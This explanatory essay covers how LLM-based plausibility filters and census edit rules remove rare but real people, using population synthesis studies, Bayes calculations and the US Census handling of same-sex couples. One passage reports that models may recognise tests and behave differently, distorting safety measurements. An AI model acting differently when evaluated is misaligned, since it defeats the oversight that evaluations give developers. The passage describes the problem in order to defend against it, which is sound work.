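# Language model plausibility filters and the erasure of atypical real people

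## What a plausibility filter is and where it is used

A plausibility filter is a data preparation step that keeps or discards each record depending on whether it seems realistic. A record may describe a real or invented person, or a scenario for testing an AI system. Many developers now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, to make this judgement. Much of what these filters remove is probably nonsense, but an accurate record of an atypical person, someone whose combination of traits is rare even if each trait alone is common, can also look unrealistic.

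*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) describes synthetic Americans created from census data. One example is a married woman of 73, born in the Philippines and now a US citizen, who has retired from a managerial job and has an income of $178,900. One field of her profile says that her household contains no children of her own under 18, and another says that children aged 5 to 17 live there. Every line would fit a well-off grandmother whose grandchildren live with her, although the two fields seem to contradict each other and the income is high for a pensioner.

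Typically, a program draws a set of traits, either one at a time from published frequencies or together from a row of survey data, and asks a language model whether they could belong to one person. If the model answers yes, the profile gets further details, such as hobbies, opinions or a way of typing; otherwise the program discards it and draws another. The profiles that pass become training or test data. If the model treats "no children" and "children aged 5 to 17" as a contradiction, the program discards the grandmother's profile. Because most people are more ordinary than she is, the next profile drawn will probably be more ordinary too.

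The finished profile is a persona, a description of a person, in prose or as a table, that developers ask a language model to imitate or serve. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes how researchers use personas in place of survey respondents and software testers. A persona can also direct a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with a chatbot. The model that accepts or rejects personas is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or accept text from another source.

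Developers use the results of these conversations as preference data and evaluation sets. Preference data consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked, and developers use it to train a model towards the answers people prefer. An evaluation set is a collection of test cases that developers keep out of training and use to measure the result. If the grandmother is missing from the preference data, the model gets no practice in suiting her, and nobody finds out whether it suits her if she is missing from the evaluation set.

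### Impossible, wrongly recorded, or rare

The word "implausible" covers several faults that need different remedies. Some profiles describe people who could not exist. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of how much variety models show when they play many different people, removed profiles such as a five-year-old accountant. Statisticians call a combination that no one can have a structural zero. The boundary between impossible and merely unusual profiles can be hard to set. The study also removed young children listed as married, a rule that works for five-year-olds but would wrongly exclude real people if applied to seventeen-year-olds, because some people marry at that age.

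Other records are wrong about someone who does exist. If a clerk types 7 instead of 73, the grandmother is recorded as a seven-year-old pensioner. Her age should be corrected, because deleting the row would remove a real woman along with the error. Had the clerk typed 63, the record would describe an unremarkable retired woman and no plausibility filter would stop it, so plausibility is weak evidence that a record is accurate.

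Some filtered profiles are merely rare. For *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can forget facts in several languages, human annotators reviewed synthetic profiles and removed those "inconsistent with common sense". Its example is a barista working fully remote. The generator may well have paired the two values at random, and a test of forgetting hardly needs to represent the workforce accurately. But the description could fit someone who operates a café's coffee machine remotely, or someone who has kept the job title while handling the shop's orders from home.

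Some atypical people are rarer than others. An incongruous persona, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending, has one trait that makes another less likely in survey data. Many such people exist, but a filter that checks for the usual pattern of traits can still mark them as mistakes.

Some designers have tried to make filters that reject impossible people but keep rare ones. *The Chameleon's Limit* deliberately kept "non-stereotypical but attested combinations", meaning unusual combinations of traits that at least one real person is known to have, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant. In *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models*, Inoshita and Harada (2025) invented people to write emotional messages and screened their profiles twice. A fixed rule first excluded pairs such as "elementary school student" and "lawyer".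 A language model then labelled each remaining profile "natural", "rare but plausible" or "implausible", and only the profiles labelled "implausible" were rejected.

The middle label gives the model an option that fits the grandmother, but a model that has seen few examples of pensioners raising schoolchildren may still answer "implausible". The risk with the fixed rule, which Inoshita and Harada describe as a whitelist, is that it admits only the combinations its designers thought to permit. A list of forbidden pairs would instead let through any absurd pair they had overlooked.

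### How a filter changes the proportions

Write p(x) for the share of type x among the candidates, and k(x) for the chance that the filter keeps a candidate of that type. After one pass, the share of type x is

q(x) = p(x)k(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x)k(x) over all types, or in other words the share of all candidates that the filter keeps. A group's share therefore shrinks whenever the filter keeps it less often than it keeps candidates on average.

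Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data, and the filter keeps 60% of the group's records and 95% of all others. Out of 100,000 records, 1,000 belong to the group, and the filter keeps 600 of them. It keeps 94,050 of the other 99,000. The group now makes up 600 of 94,650 records, or about 0.63%, so it has lost more than a third of its share. If all the group's records were genuine, the filter's false rejection rate for the group, the share of genuine records it discards, was 40%.

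The overall keep rate in this example is 94.65%. If the filter had removed the whole group, the rate would have been 94.05%, and a developer who watched only the total would hardly have noticed. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports that an LLM judge kept 95.5% of 795,743 candidate personas, which the pipeline then thinned to 743,010 for variety. The judge rejected about 35,600 profiles, more than four times the size of a group that makes up 1% of the candidates. Most of the rejected profiles may have been incoherent, but the keep rate doesn't show how many were only unusual.

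Replacing rejected profiles restores the number of profiles but not the balance among them. For *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025), human reviewers removed any profile that did not seem plausible, and the researchers generated new ones until they again had 300. As long as the replacements come from the same source and face the same reviewers, the proportions remain those of q.

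A pipeline can instead keep the traits fixed and have the model rewrite the record. *CasualSynth* (2026) derives the same formula for this case, with k(x) as the chance that a model produces an acceptable record within a set number of attempts. It also proves that retries with feedback bring the accepted data closer to the intended mix, assuming feedback does not lower the chance of success. In the example above, three independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of success, would raise the group's survival from 60% to 93.6% and its final share to about 0.94%. Retries help if the record was rejected for how it was written, but not if the judge rejects the combination of traits itself, such as a pensioner with schoolchildren.

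The formula is much older than language models. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, traces the idea to a 1934 paper by the statistician R. A. Fisher. In Rao's version, k is the chance that an event enters the record, and one of his examples concerns skulls from ancient graves. Researchers could measure a skull's capacity only if it was intact. Rao suspected that small skulls survived burial better, which would make the average capacity of intact skulls lower than that of the population. So he used the intact skulls to work out how capacity depends on length, breadth and height, and applied the relation to broken skulls on which some of these measurements could still be taken. In at least two collections, the broken skulls turned out to be larger on average.

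Rao could do this because he had the fragments. A developer who stores rejected profiles can similarly study them to estimate k for different groups. Dividing each group's share by its k, and rescaling the shares to add up to one, recovers the original proportions. But the correction gives more weight to the members who survived, and they are poor substitutes if the filter removed a particular kind of person within the group.

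### Why developers filter at all

A filter can make the data more accurate even when it reduces some group's share, because the starting distribution p describes the candidates, and the candidates may not represent the population well. For example, a program that draws age and occupation separately will produce five-year-old accountants, and a filter that removes them brings the data closer to reality.

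Models that write whole personas also contradict themselves. *Synthia* (2025), which generates personas from social media posts, used an LLM judge to mark inconsistent passages. About six in a thousand personas in a comparison set contained at least one contradiction, more than three times the rate in Synthia's own set. These rates are low, and they cover only contradictions within a text, which is a narrower fault than describing an unlikely person. But such faults can spread once they reach the training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats filtering and scoring as ordinary stages in producing synthetic data, and warns that without them models readily learn the artifacts of their teacher models.

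Removing a bad persona at the start also saves the most work, because each persona can be used in many later steps. Castricato and colleagues have 317,200 preference pairs for 1,586 personas, or 200 each, so a persona that made no sense would have spoiled 200 pairs.

During evaluation, models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently because of it. The ability to recognise a test is known as evaluation awareness, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that even small mismatches between a test and ordinary use can trigger it and distort safety measurements. Developers therefore apply realism filters, which are plausibility filters for test scenarios and simulated messages. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a tool for auditing models, counts implausible user behaviour among the cues to avoid.

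*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) makes a good case for realism, arguing that chatbot tests with simulated users are valid only if the simulated conversations represent real ones. Evaluators often show a judge one conversation at a time and ask how realistic it seems, but the study compares a whole collection of simulated conversations with a collection of real ones. This difference matters for personas too, because a thousand personas can each be believable and still include no pensioner raising her grandchildren.

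### Deleting a real record and never generating a synthetic one

When a filter deletes a real woman's record, she may be left out of a count that decides how much money her district receives, or out of a medical study whose results her doctor will later apply to her. The error can in principle be corrected, because the original row may survive in an archive and someone can ask her how old she is.

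When a filter rejects a synthetic profile, no real person loses a record. Any harm comes later, to people who resemble the rejected profile and use a system that developers trained and tested without data on anyone like them. That harm is harder to trace to a single decision, and it depends on whether other data include similar people.

Such a profile may also be missing before any filter runs. Doan and colleagues instruct their generating models that someone in their twenties is "junior/early-career, not a senior overseeing a team". A woman of 27 who has taken over the family firm will therefore seldom appear among the candidates or the rejections, and her absence will not show in the keep rate. Rao describes a parallel in genetics, where couples who both carry the gene for albinism but have no albino child look like any other couple. A study that finds families through their albino children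 misses these couples completely, and reweighting cannot restore a group that has no members in the data.

The same instructions protect other atypical people, for example by telling the models that a person from a farming region can be a software tester. Doan and colleagues also draw occupations independently of region, because too many of their early Swiss profiles were of watchmakers or software engineers. The finished bank is still younger, more educated and more comfortable with technology than a representative population, though the sampling alone, without the judge, could have caused this skew.

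PersonaFactory also repairs some profiles before judging them again. It raises a digital skill level that seems too low for a technical job, and it rewrites job titles that do not suit the person's age. These repairs keep the profile in the bank but can remove the trait that made it unusual. That reduces variety among invented people, and the same edit to a living person's record could make the record false.

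Some pipelines fall between the two cases. Castricato and colleagues start from the survey answers of real Americans. When their model rejects a draw, the respondent's record stays in the census file, but a combination of traits that a real person reported may never reach the benchmark.

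## How common rare combinations are, and why they resemble errors

A filter that rejects a single rare combination of traits affects very few people, but a population contains so many rare combinations that a large share of people can have one. The clearest counts come from transport research. Planners who simulate the daily journeys of everyone in a city need a list of residents with their ages, jobs and cars, but they usually have a survey of only 1% to 5% of residents. They generate the rest from the survey, which is called population synthesis.

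Kim and Bansal (2022), in *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, combined South Korean household travel surveys from 2010, 2016 and 2021 into a dataset of 1,066,319 people. Each record lists 13 traits: age, gender, household income, household size, type of home, whether a child lives there, car ownership, driving licence, type of work, working days per week, student status, usual means of travel and usual time of departure. They sorted the values into 70 categories, including 17 age bands and nine types of work. They treated the full dataset as the population and drew a 5% sample of about 53,000 people.

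The population held 264,005 distinct combinations of the 13 traits, but only 30,837 of them, or 11.7%, appeared in the sample. These were mostly common combinations, and they covered 56.4% of the population. The other 43.6%, about 465,000 people, had combinations that were missing from the sample. On average, two people shared each missing combination, compared with nearly 20 for each combination in the sample. Chance alone would produce a gap of this kind, because a 5% sample has a 5% chance of including a combination that only one person has, a 40% chance if ten people have it, and a 99% chance if a hundred do.

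Most of these 465,000 people would probably not seem odd to anyone. A 43-year-old man who works in sales, lives in a three-person household and cycles to work outside the rush hour may be the only person in the data with his 13 traits, but nobody would take his record for a mistake. So although a check against the sample would reject 43.6% of real people, a language model asked whether the same people seem realistic would presumably reject far fewer.

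The share of people with rare combinations also depends on how many traits a record has. In *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026) counted 4,282 combinations of seven traits in a Montreal survey of 162,588 people. A 1% sample contained 14.7% of the combinations, which covered 78.2% of the people. The remaining 22% or so had combinations that did not appear in the sample. In small datasets, a few traits can be enough to single people out. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) examined datasets of texts that annotators had rated for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. It found that many combinations of traits such as gender, age, race and education belonged to only one annotator. Many of these combinations seemed to be rare in the general population too.

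### Sampling zeros and structural zeros

*Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (Garrido, Borysov and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem with three nested sets. The largest contains every possible combination of the categories, sensible or not. The second contains the combinations that people in the population really have, and the smallest contains those that appear in the survey. With the Korean categories, about 197 million combinations are possible, 264,005 occur in the population and 30,837 appear in the sample.

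A sampling zero is a combination that someone in the population has but nobody in the sample does. A structural zero is a combination that nobody in the population can have, such as being a small child and holding a driving licence. Both have a count of zero in the sample, so we cannot use the count to tell a rare person from an impossible one. Resampling the survey does not help, because it only repeats the combinations already there. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026), which compares ways of forecasting a population, therefore uses two generative models to widen the pool of people before resampling it.

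Nobody has a full list of the middle set, so researchers use a large survey instead and call any combination missing from it a "structural zero". Kim and Bansal count a combination as infeasible if none of their 1,066,319 respondents had it, although South Korea has more than 50 million people. Later studies of the same data differ on how much this matters. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, assume that the survey misses very few real combinations. Tang, Lu and Feng (2025), in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, expect it to miss real Koreans much as the 5% sample misses survey respondents.

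The second view seems more likely. If the missing combinations have an average of two people each, most of them must belong to three or fewer people in a million, and another million respondents would surely include new combinations. Some of the people these studies call "infeasible" are therefore real. The studies can also count an impossible combination as feasible, because a single typing error among the million records can produce one.

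Some definitions of "impossible" are looser still. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that the word sometimes means "very unlikely", and that a modeller may rule out such combinations to keep the problem manageable. Their example is the assumption that children under 15 have no income, which is reasonable for a traffic forecast but excludes child actors. Abbasi and colleagues list "a young person in full retirement" among their logically impossible combinations, though some people retire young because of illness or after selling a business.

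*Demographic Pluralism* (2026), a method for predicting how opinions vary within a country, goes further and removes groups because they are unlikely. It lists combinations of traits and weights each one by multiplying the shares of its traits, as if the traits were independent. It deletes the groups with a weight of zero, then has a language model remove "unlikely nonzero combinations". This second step makes sense because multiplying shares gives too much weight to combinations of traits that seldom go together. Removing one small group hardly changes a national estimate, but removing many could change it a good deal, especially if the method uses enough traits to split the population as finely as the Korean data does.

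### Feasibility, diversity and the trade-off between them

Kim and Bansal score a generator on feasibility, which they calculate as precision, and on diversity, which they calculate as recall:

precision = generated people whose combination occurs in the population / all generated people

recall = people in the population whose combination occurs in the generated data / all people in the population

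Copying the sample gives 100% precision and 56.4% recall. A program that produced each of the 197 million combinations once would reach 100% recall, but its precision would be about 0.13%.

Any useful generator compromises between producing real combinations that are missing from the sample (sampling zeros) and avoiding impossible ones (structural zeros). Improving one tends to worsen the other because neither kind appears in the sample. A generator that stays close to known records produces few impossible people but misses many rare ones, and one that moves further from those records produces more of both.

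Kim and Bansal tried to use distance from the sample to separate real but unsampled people from impossible ones. They assumed that the real people would usually resemble someone in the sample more closely, and this was true on average in their models' output. So they added a penalty to the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces records and the other learns to tell them from real ones. The penalty grew with the distance between each generated record and its nearest neighbour in the sample.

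Precision rose from 79.7% to 89.0%, while recall fell from 80.2% to 74.7%. The drop in recall corresponds to about 59,000 people in the population whose combinations the generator no longer produced. Increasing the penalty's weight raised precision and lowered recall even more. The penalty works much like a plausibility filter that checks how closely a person resembles people already on record. Kim and Bansal warn that the penalty can wrongly remove real combinations.

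A record's distance from other records is probably less useful for spotting clerical errors than for spotting a generator's mistakes. A typing error changes one field of a real record, and many rare people also differ from a common type in only one trait. If a clerk enters a 73-year-old pensioner's age as 7, the other 12 of the record's 13 traits are still correct.

Models that recover rare combinations can also generate many impossible ones. Garrido and colleagues trained models on a Danish travel survey and counted how many structural zeros (impossible combinations) each model generated for every sampling zero (a possible combination missing from the training data) it recovered. Their best model, a GAN, generated about 20 when the traits allowed 9,801 combinations and about 140 when they allowed 830 million. Drawing each trait separately generated more than 3,000 in the second case. The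 true figures must be lower, because the researchers counted every combination missing from a held-out part of the survey as a structural zero, even if it was possible. Still, the figures help explain why a developer who draws traits separately would want a filter.

### How recent methods fare

Lim and colleagues tested whether a language model's general knowledge could ease the trade-off. They first gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, some records from the 5% Korean sample as examples and asked it to generate more. They also turned the whole sample into sentences and used them to fine-tune (further train) a much smaller model, an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained one variant with the traits in random order and another with the traits in an order learned from the data, in which student status, for example, came before age and type of work. Tang and colleagues trained a diffusion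 model, which learns to turn random noise into records step by step.

| Method | Study | Recall | Precision | Distinct combinations produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the 5% sample | Kim and Bansal | 56.4% | 100% | 30,837 |
| GAN | Kim and Bansal | 80.2% | 79.7% | 279,336 |
| GAN with distance penalty | Kim and Bansal | 74.7% | 89.0% | 155,586 |
| GPT-4o with examples | Lim and colleagues | 50.2% | 84.6% | 40,666 |
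| Fine-tuned GPT-2, random order | Lim and colleagues | 80.3% | 90.8% | 180,504 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, learned order | Lim and colleagues | 76.0% | 95.3% | 120,541 |
| Diffusion model | Tang and colleagues | 83.8% | 81.1% | 288,862 |

GPT-4o covered less of the population than a plain copy of the sample would have. Lim and colleagues explain that a model prompted in this way tends to repeat the combinations that are most common in its training text and its examples. Newer models may do better. The fine-tuned GPT-2 did much better than GPT-4o on both measures, so a language model can learn rare combinations if it is trained on enough records. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not clearly better than smaller ones.

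The fine-tuned models have high recall but can still miss many combinations. The variant with the learned order produced 120,541 distinct combinations, some of them infeasible, so it must have missed more than half of the 264,005 in the population, even though it covered 76% of the people. Recall counts people, so a model can score well by reproducing the common types. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of 100 people and nine combinations. A model that covers only the four most common combinations and one that covers all but the most common both reach 70% recall.

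The researchers could also adjust the trade-off by changing the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words. Raising the temperature produced more rare people but also more impossible ones. Lowering it produced more typical people and fewer errors, and longer fine-tuning had much the same effect.

In August 2026, Abbasi and colleagues added a stricter measure, novelty, which is the share of the combinations missing from the sample that the generator recovers. They trained a GAN on a 1% sample of their Montreal data, with penalties for turning different random inputs into similar people. Feasibility rose from 89.8% to 91.9–93.5%, depending on the penalty, and novelty rose from 60.0% to 63.7–70.6%. Better training can therefore improve both measures at once, at least up to a point.

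Matching the number of people with each rare combination was harder. When Abbasi and colleagues also took into account how many people had each missing combination, and gave no credit for producing too many, the best score was 57.9%. These scores are not directly comparable with the Korean ones, because the Montreal data has fewer traits and the researchers used a smaller sample.

### The chance that an odd record is genuine

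When a rare combination appears in a real dataset, the question is whether the person really has it or someone made a mistake. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, supplies the answer. Let A mean that a person truly has the combination, and C that the record shows it. Then

P(A | C) = P(C | A)P(A) / [P(C | A)P(A) + P(C | not A)P(not A)]

Write r for the share of people who truly have the combination, and e for the chance that an error gives it to someone who does not. If every true case enters the data correctly, P(C | A) is 1 and the formula becomes

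P(A | C) = r / [r + (1 − r)e]

Suppose 100 people in a dataset of a million records truly have a rare combination, and a coding error assigns it to one in every 1,000 of the others. The error creates about 1,000 false cases, so only about 9% of the roughly 1,100 records with the combination are correct.

The same error does little harm to a large group. If 10,000 people had the combination, about 91% of the apparent cases would be genuine. With 1,000 people the figure would be 50%, and with ten it would be 1%. A group can therefore look like noise simply because it is small, even when clerks record its members as carefully as everyone else.

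The share of apparent cases that are genuine depends on how often errors produce that particular combination. If one record in 1,000 contained an error but the errors were spread evenly over 100 combinations, each combination would receive ten false cases, and 91% of the apparent cases in our group of 100 would be genuine. The 9% figure applies where a common error always produces the same combination, as when a wrong tick in the sex box of the US census makes a husband and wife look like a same-sex couple.

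A check that flagged every record whose combination of traits is missing from the 5% Korean sample would flag about 436,000 people out of a million. If one record in 1,000 were wrong, at most 1,000 of the flagged records would be errors and more than 99% would be genuine, assuming the survey itself is accurate. A rare combination is therefore weak evidence of an error unless one also knows which errors are common.

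A developer has to decide what to do with the 1,100 cases. Deleting them all removes 1,000 errors and 100 correct records, which improves the dataset if one counts only wrong rows, but it also erases the group. Keeping them all makes the group look 11 times its true size, and most of its apparent members are other people. If the real members earned 20,000 a year on average and everyone else earned 50,000, the group's apparent average would be about 47,000. A researcher might then conclude that the group has no particular problem with low pay.

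Giving each record a weight of one eleventh corrects the size of the group, but the average stays at 47,000. To correct the average too, the developer has to find out which records are genuine.

### What a second signal adds

Further evidence changes the odds according to how much more often it appears with genuine records than with false ones. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | genuine) / P(evidence | false)

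In the example, the odds that a record is genuine start at 1 to 10. Suppose the developer can compare the records with tax files, which confirm 95% of the genuine records and wrongly appear to confirm 5% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 19, so a confirmed record has odds of 19 to 10, or a 66% chance of being genuine. Out of 100 genuine records and 1,000 false ones, the tax files would confirm 95 genuine records and 50 false ones, leaving five genuine records among the 955 unconfirmed ones. A second check of the same quality would raise the chance to 97% for records that pass both.

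This works only if the new evidence does not repeat the original mistake. An age field that a program calculates from the date of birth will always agree with that date, even when it is wrong, so the agreement is not evidence that the date is right. The two ratios can simply be multiplied only if the second check is also independent of the first, so two tax files that draw on the same employer's form count as one check.

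A language model's judgment of what is normal fails this test. All 1,100 records show the same combination, so a model given only that combination cannot distinguish the 100 genuine records from the 1,000 false ones. If it rejects every record as implausible, the group disappears. If it accepts 60% of them at random, 60 genuine records and 600 false ones remain. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance that any one of the remaining records is genuine is still 9%.

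The model's output may well reflect how rare such people are, but the calculation already includes that rarity as r. A developer who starts from odds of 1 to 10 and then lowers them further because the model assigned the record a low probability counts the rarity twice. Asking a second model the same question adds no information if it is also given only the combination.

Where no reliable figure for r exists, a model's estimate could be better than nothing. GPT-4o's poor coverage of the Korean population suggests, however, that such estimates may be least reliable for small groups. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) had two language models invent answers to a US health survey without showing them any examples. The models had more trouble with variables that had many categories or rare ones. But in some cases a population built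 from the invented answers was more accurate than one built from the real survey, so a model's general knowledge has some value.

A model can also help by reading the rest of the record. If a seven-year-old pensioner has been married for 50 years, the age is almost certainly wrong, while a disability pension would help explain why a woman of 30 is retired. A model may notice such details faster than a clerk would. They help separate genuine records from false ones to the extent that they appear more often in one kind than in the other, which a developer can check by testing the filter on records known to be genuine.

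Synthetic people call for a different calculation because an invented profile has no true record to recover. The test is whether the generator produces a combination more often than real people have it. Suppose it produces 1,100 such profiles in a million when the true number is 100. Keeping one in 11 at random brings the group to about the right size, and it does not matter which ones are kept if the profiles are otherwise alike. Among real records, where 100 are genuine and 1,000 are errors, the same random selection would keep about nine genuine people and 91 errors. A judge that gives every copy of a profile the same answer keeps all 1,100 or none of them. To keep the right number, a developer needs a reliable figure for the group's true size, which a census may supply for two or three traits but seldom for 13.

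## Census and survey edits that removed real people

Statistical offices screened records for implausible people long before language models existed. Under rules called edits, a program compares the answers on a form and changes one if two conflict. Unlike most of the filters described so far, an edit usually keeps the record. The person still counts towards the total, but their record may lose the trait that made them unusual.

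In an unusually well documented case, the US Census Bureau for years overwrote the answers of same-sex couples who said they were married. It also counted many married opposite-sex couples as same-sex because of a wrong mark on a form.

### Two rules for the same contradiction

US census forms ask how each person is related to the householder, the person in whose name the home is owned or rented. In 1990 the possible answers included "husband/wife" and "unmarried partner". The form also asked for each person's sex. If a woman listed another woman as her wife, the Census Bureau's program treated the answers as a contradiction.

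O'Connell and Lofquist (2009), in *Counting Same-sex Couples*, explain that the 1990 program usually kept the marriage and changed the partner's sex. If both spouses were women, for example, the second became a man in the data, and the couple was counted as an opposite-sex married couple. According to the Census Bureau's *Technical Note on Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Data* (2001), the program could also keep the partner's sex and replace the relationship with one based on answers from nearby households. The partner could then become a sibling or, if the two were at least 15 years apart in age, a parent or child. Black, Gates and colleagues (2007), in *The Measurement of Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Couples in the 2000 U.S. Census*, report that the choice depended partly on the marital status question. The program changed a partner's sex if the couple had also answered "currently married", and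 changed the relationship if they had not.

In the 2000 census, when same-sex couples reported being married, the Census Bureau left both sexes as reported and changed "husband/wife" to "unmarried partner". One reason was the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996, which defined marriage for federal purposes as the union of one man and one woman. Another was that people answered the question about sex more consistently than any other on the form, so that answer seemed the wrong one to change.

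The Bureau had also moved marital status to a longer form that went to only one household in six. Without that answer, guessing relationships statistically would have produced too many siblings, parents and children. The Bureau did not want to assign a relationship at random to people who had clearly reported a close one.

No US state licensed same-sex marriages in 2000, so few if any of these couples could have been legally married. Some had registered a domestic partnership or civil union, and others regarded themselves as married. Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in May 2004, but the Bureau kept the edit for the 2010 census and for the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. By the end of 2007, Massachusetts had recorded 11,145 same-sex marriages. If any of these couples correctly answered "husband/wife" in the survey, the published data showed them as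 unmarried.

### Who was in the merged category

The 2000 census counted about 594,000 same-sex couples and labelled them all unmarried partners. O'Connell and Lofquist found that 253,000 of them, or 43%, had originally reported being spouses.

The Bureau had already studied what merging the two groups would do. In *Unbinding the Ties*, Fields and Clark (1999) used unedited forms from a 1998 census rehearsal in Sacramento, California, and around Columbia, South Carolina.

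| Same-sex couples in the 1998 rehearsal | Sacramento | Columbia area |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as spouses | 360 | 849 |
| Reported as unmarried partners | 819 | 326 |
| Spouses with children at home | 50–60% | 45–50% |
| Unmarried partners with children at home | 8–20% | 18–22% |

The reported spouses were also older and less likely to have attended college. Fields and Clark concluded that the edit combined two distinct groups and misrepresented both. The mix would vary by place, since reported spouses would make up about 30% of the merged category in Sacramento and 70% around Columbia.

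In Fields and Clark's counts, same-sex spouses were 0.72% of all couples who reported a marriage in Sacramento and 0.77% around Columbia. One would expect such similar rates in two very different places if a small, steady share of husbands and wives had marked the wrong sex. Fields and Clark were somewhat reassured that most of the reported spouses also gave their marital status as married. But a husband and wife with one wrong mark would have given that answer too, so it could not show whether the sex was right.

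Black and colleagues used children to estimate how many of the couples in the 2000 data were genuine. They looked at couples whose marital status the Bureau had altered, a sign that they had originally reported a marriage. Among those recorded as two women, 52.0% had children at home. Given the couples' ages, education and ethnicity, the researchers predicted 55.2% if all of them were really opposite-sex married couples and 21.7% if all were really female couples. If s is the genuine share, then

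0.520 = 0.217s + 0.552(1 − s)

which gives an s of about 0.096. Roughly 90% of these "female couples" were therefore probably a man and a woman. For those recorded as two men, the figure was 83%.

The calculation assumes that female couples who call themselves married are no more likely to have children than other female couples. If they are more likely to have children, the share of genuine same-sex couples among them is higher than calculated. Black and colleagues could not test this assumption, but a separate estimate based on how often people marked the wrong sex gave a similar overall result, that more than 40% of all same-sex couples in the 2000 data were probably misclassified.

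The 1990 rule was probably right about most of the couples whose records it changed, because one partner's sex had been recorded wrongly, but it also gave a false sex to members of genuine same-sex couples. The 2000 rule kept the genuine couples in the count, along with couples recorded as same-sex by mistake. A rule that used only the two conflicting answers had to treat both kinds of couple alike. The Bureau believed its 2000 figures were better than those for 1990, while Black and colleagues concluded that they were less accurate.

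### The inflated count of 2010

The 2010 census found 901,997 same-sex couples, 52% more than the American Community Survey found in the same year. O'Connell and Feliz (2011), in *Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census*, traced much of the gap to the paper form that census-takers used at homes that had not mailed back their own. According to the Pew Research Center (2011), in *Census Bureau: Flaws in Same-Sex Couple Data*, the form arranged the questions in a grid, and census-takers had to enter information about the same person on two pages. The survey's interviewers used computers that prompted them to check the answers whenever someone reported a same-sex spouse.

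O'Connell and Feliz estimated that wrong marks or scanning errors turned about ten in every 1,000 opposite-sex couples into same-sex couples on the follow-up forms, and about three in every 1,000 on the posted forms. Error rates were similar for married and unmarried couples, but there were 56.5 million opposite-sex married couples and 6.8 million unmarried ones. As in the Bayes calculation in the previous section, a low error rate in a very large group produced enough false cases to overwhelm the count of a small group.

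| Same-sex couples in the 2010 census | Original count | Revised estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried partners | 552,620 | 514,735 | 7% |
| Spouses | 349,377 | 131,729 | 62% |
| Total | 901,997 | 646,464 | 28% |

The errors also changed the geographic pattern. In the original count, a band of southern states from Georgia to New Mexico had above-average shares of same-sex spouses, even though all of them prohibited same-sex marriage. In the revised estimates, every state in the band fell below the national average.

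### Checking sex against first names

To revise the count, the Bureau gave each first name a score for each state:

index = 1,000 × (times a man reported the name) / (times anyone reported it)

O'Connell and Feliz removed couples recorded as two men if either man's name scored 50 or less, meaning at least 95% of people with that name were women. They removed couples recorded as two women if either woman's name scored 950 or more.

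In Texas the check removed 9,351 of the 31,763 couples recorded as two men. The conflicting name belonged to the householder in 2,193 couples and to the partner in 7,193, with 35 couples in both groups. Mistakes in marking sex would produce this imbalance, because most married couples list the husband as the householder and only a mistake on the wife's line would record them as two men.

The check could make mistakes in either direction. It left in couples with names that both sexes use, such as Kelly or Morgan, and it had no score for blank or very rare names. It could remove a genuine couple if one partner's name was more typical of the other sex. Two men in Texas, one of them an Italian called Andrea, would probably have been dropped from the revised count. A couple that included a transgender woman who still used her former name on forms might have been dropped too. Scoring names by state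 helped with some regional differences. Pew gives the example of Jean, which is likely to be a woman's name in Wyoming but may well be a man's in Louisiana.

In *Matching survey data with administrative records*, Kreider and Lofquist (2015) later tested the revision against Social Security files. They linked about 57.5 million couples from the 2010 census and found that 73% of the couples reported as same-sex spouses were opposite-sex in those files. The name check had removed 62%, so it probably missed some errors. About 15% of people in these couples had names that the check could not use. When a name clearly indicated one sex, it matched the Social Security record at least 97% of the time.

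Kreider and Lofquist's survey data also suggest how many genuine couples a name check might reject. Among people in reported same-sex marriages whose recorded sex matched their Social Security file, 3.3% of householders and 4.6% of spouses had first names associated with the other sex. Since one conflicting name is enough to remove a couple, such a check could wrongly reject up to about 8% of genuine couples. The 2010 check would have rejected fewer, because it ignored names that were less than 95% male or female.

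The Social Security files also contain errors. Kreider and Lofquist had to match people by details such as name, address and age, so some matches were probably wrong. About 1% of couples included someone whose recorded sex had changed over time.

The revision also did not check the names of couples recorded as opposite-sex, so it missed cases where a clerk had recorded one woman in a female couple as a man. In *Editing Unmarried Couples in Census Bureau Data*, O'Connell and Gooding (2007) estimated the effect of using names to correct everyone's sex. In a test census, about 1% to 2% of opposite-sex couples had a name that conflicted with a recorded sex. Applied to the 59 million such couples in 2000, these rates would have raised the number of same-sex couples from 594,391 to between 1.1 and 1.6 million.

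Most of the additional couples would probably have been men and women with unusual names. Kreider and Lofquist later examined couples who reported an opposite-sex marriage but had one partner whose reported sex differed from their Social Security record. Only about 3% of the people in those couples had names that conflicted with the sex they reported. A check that works well on a small, suspicious group can therefore do a lot of damage when applied to everyone.

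### From changing answers to asking again

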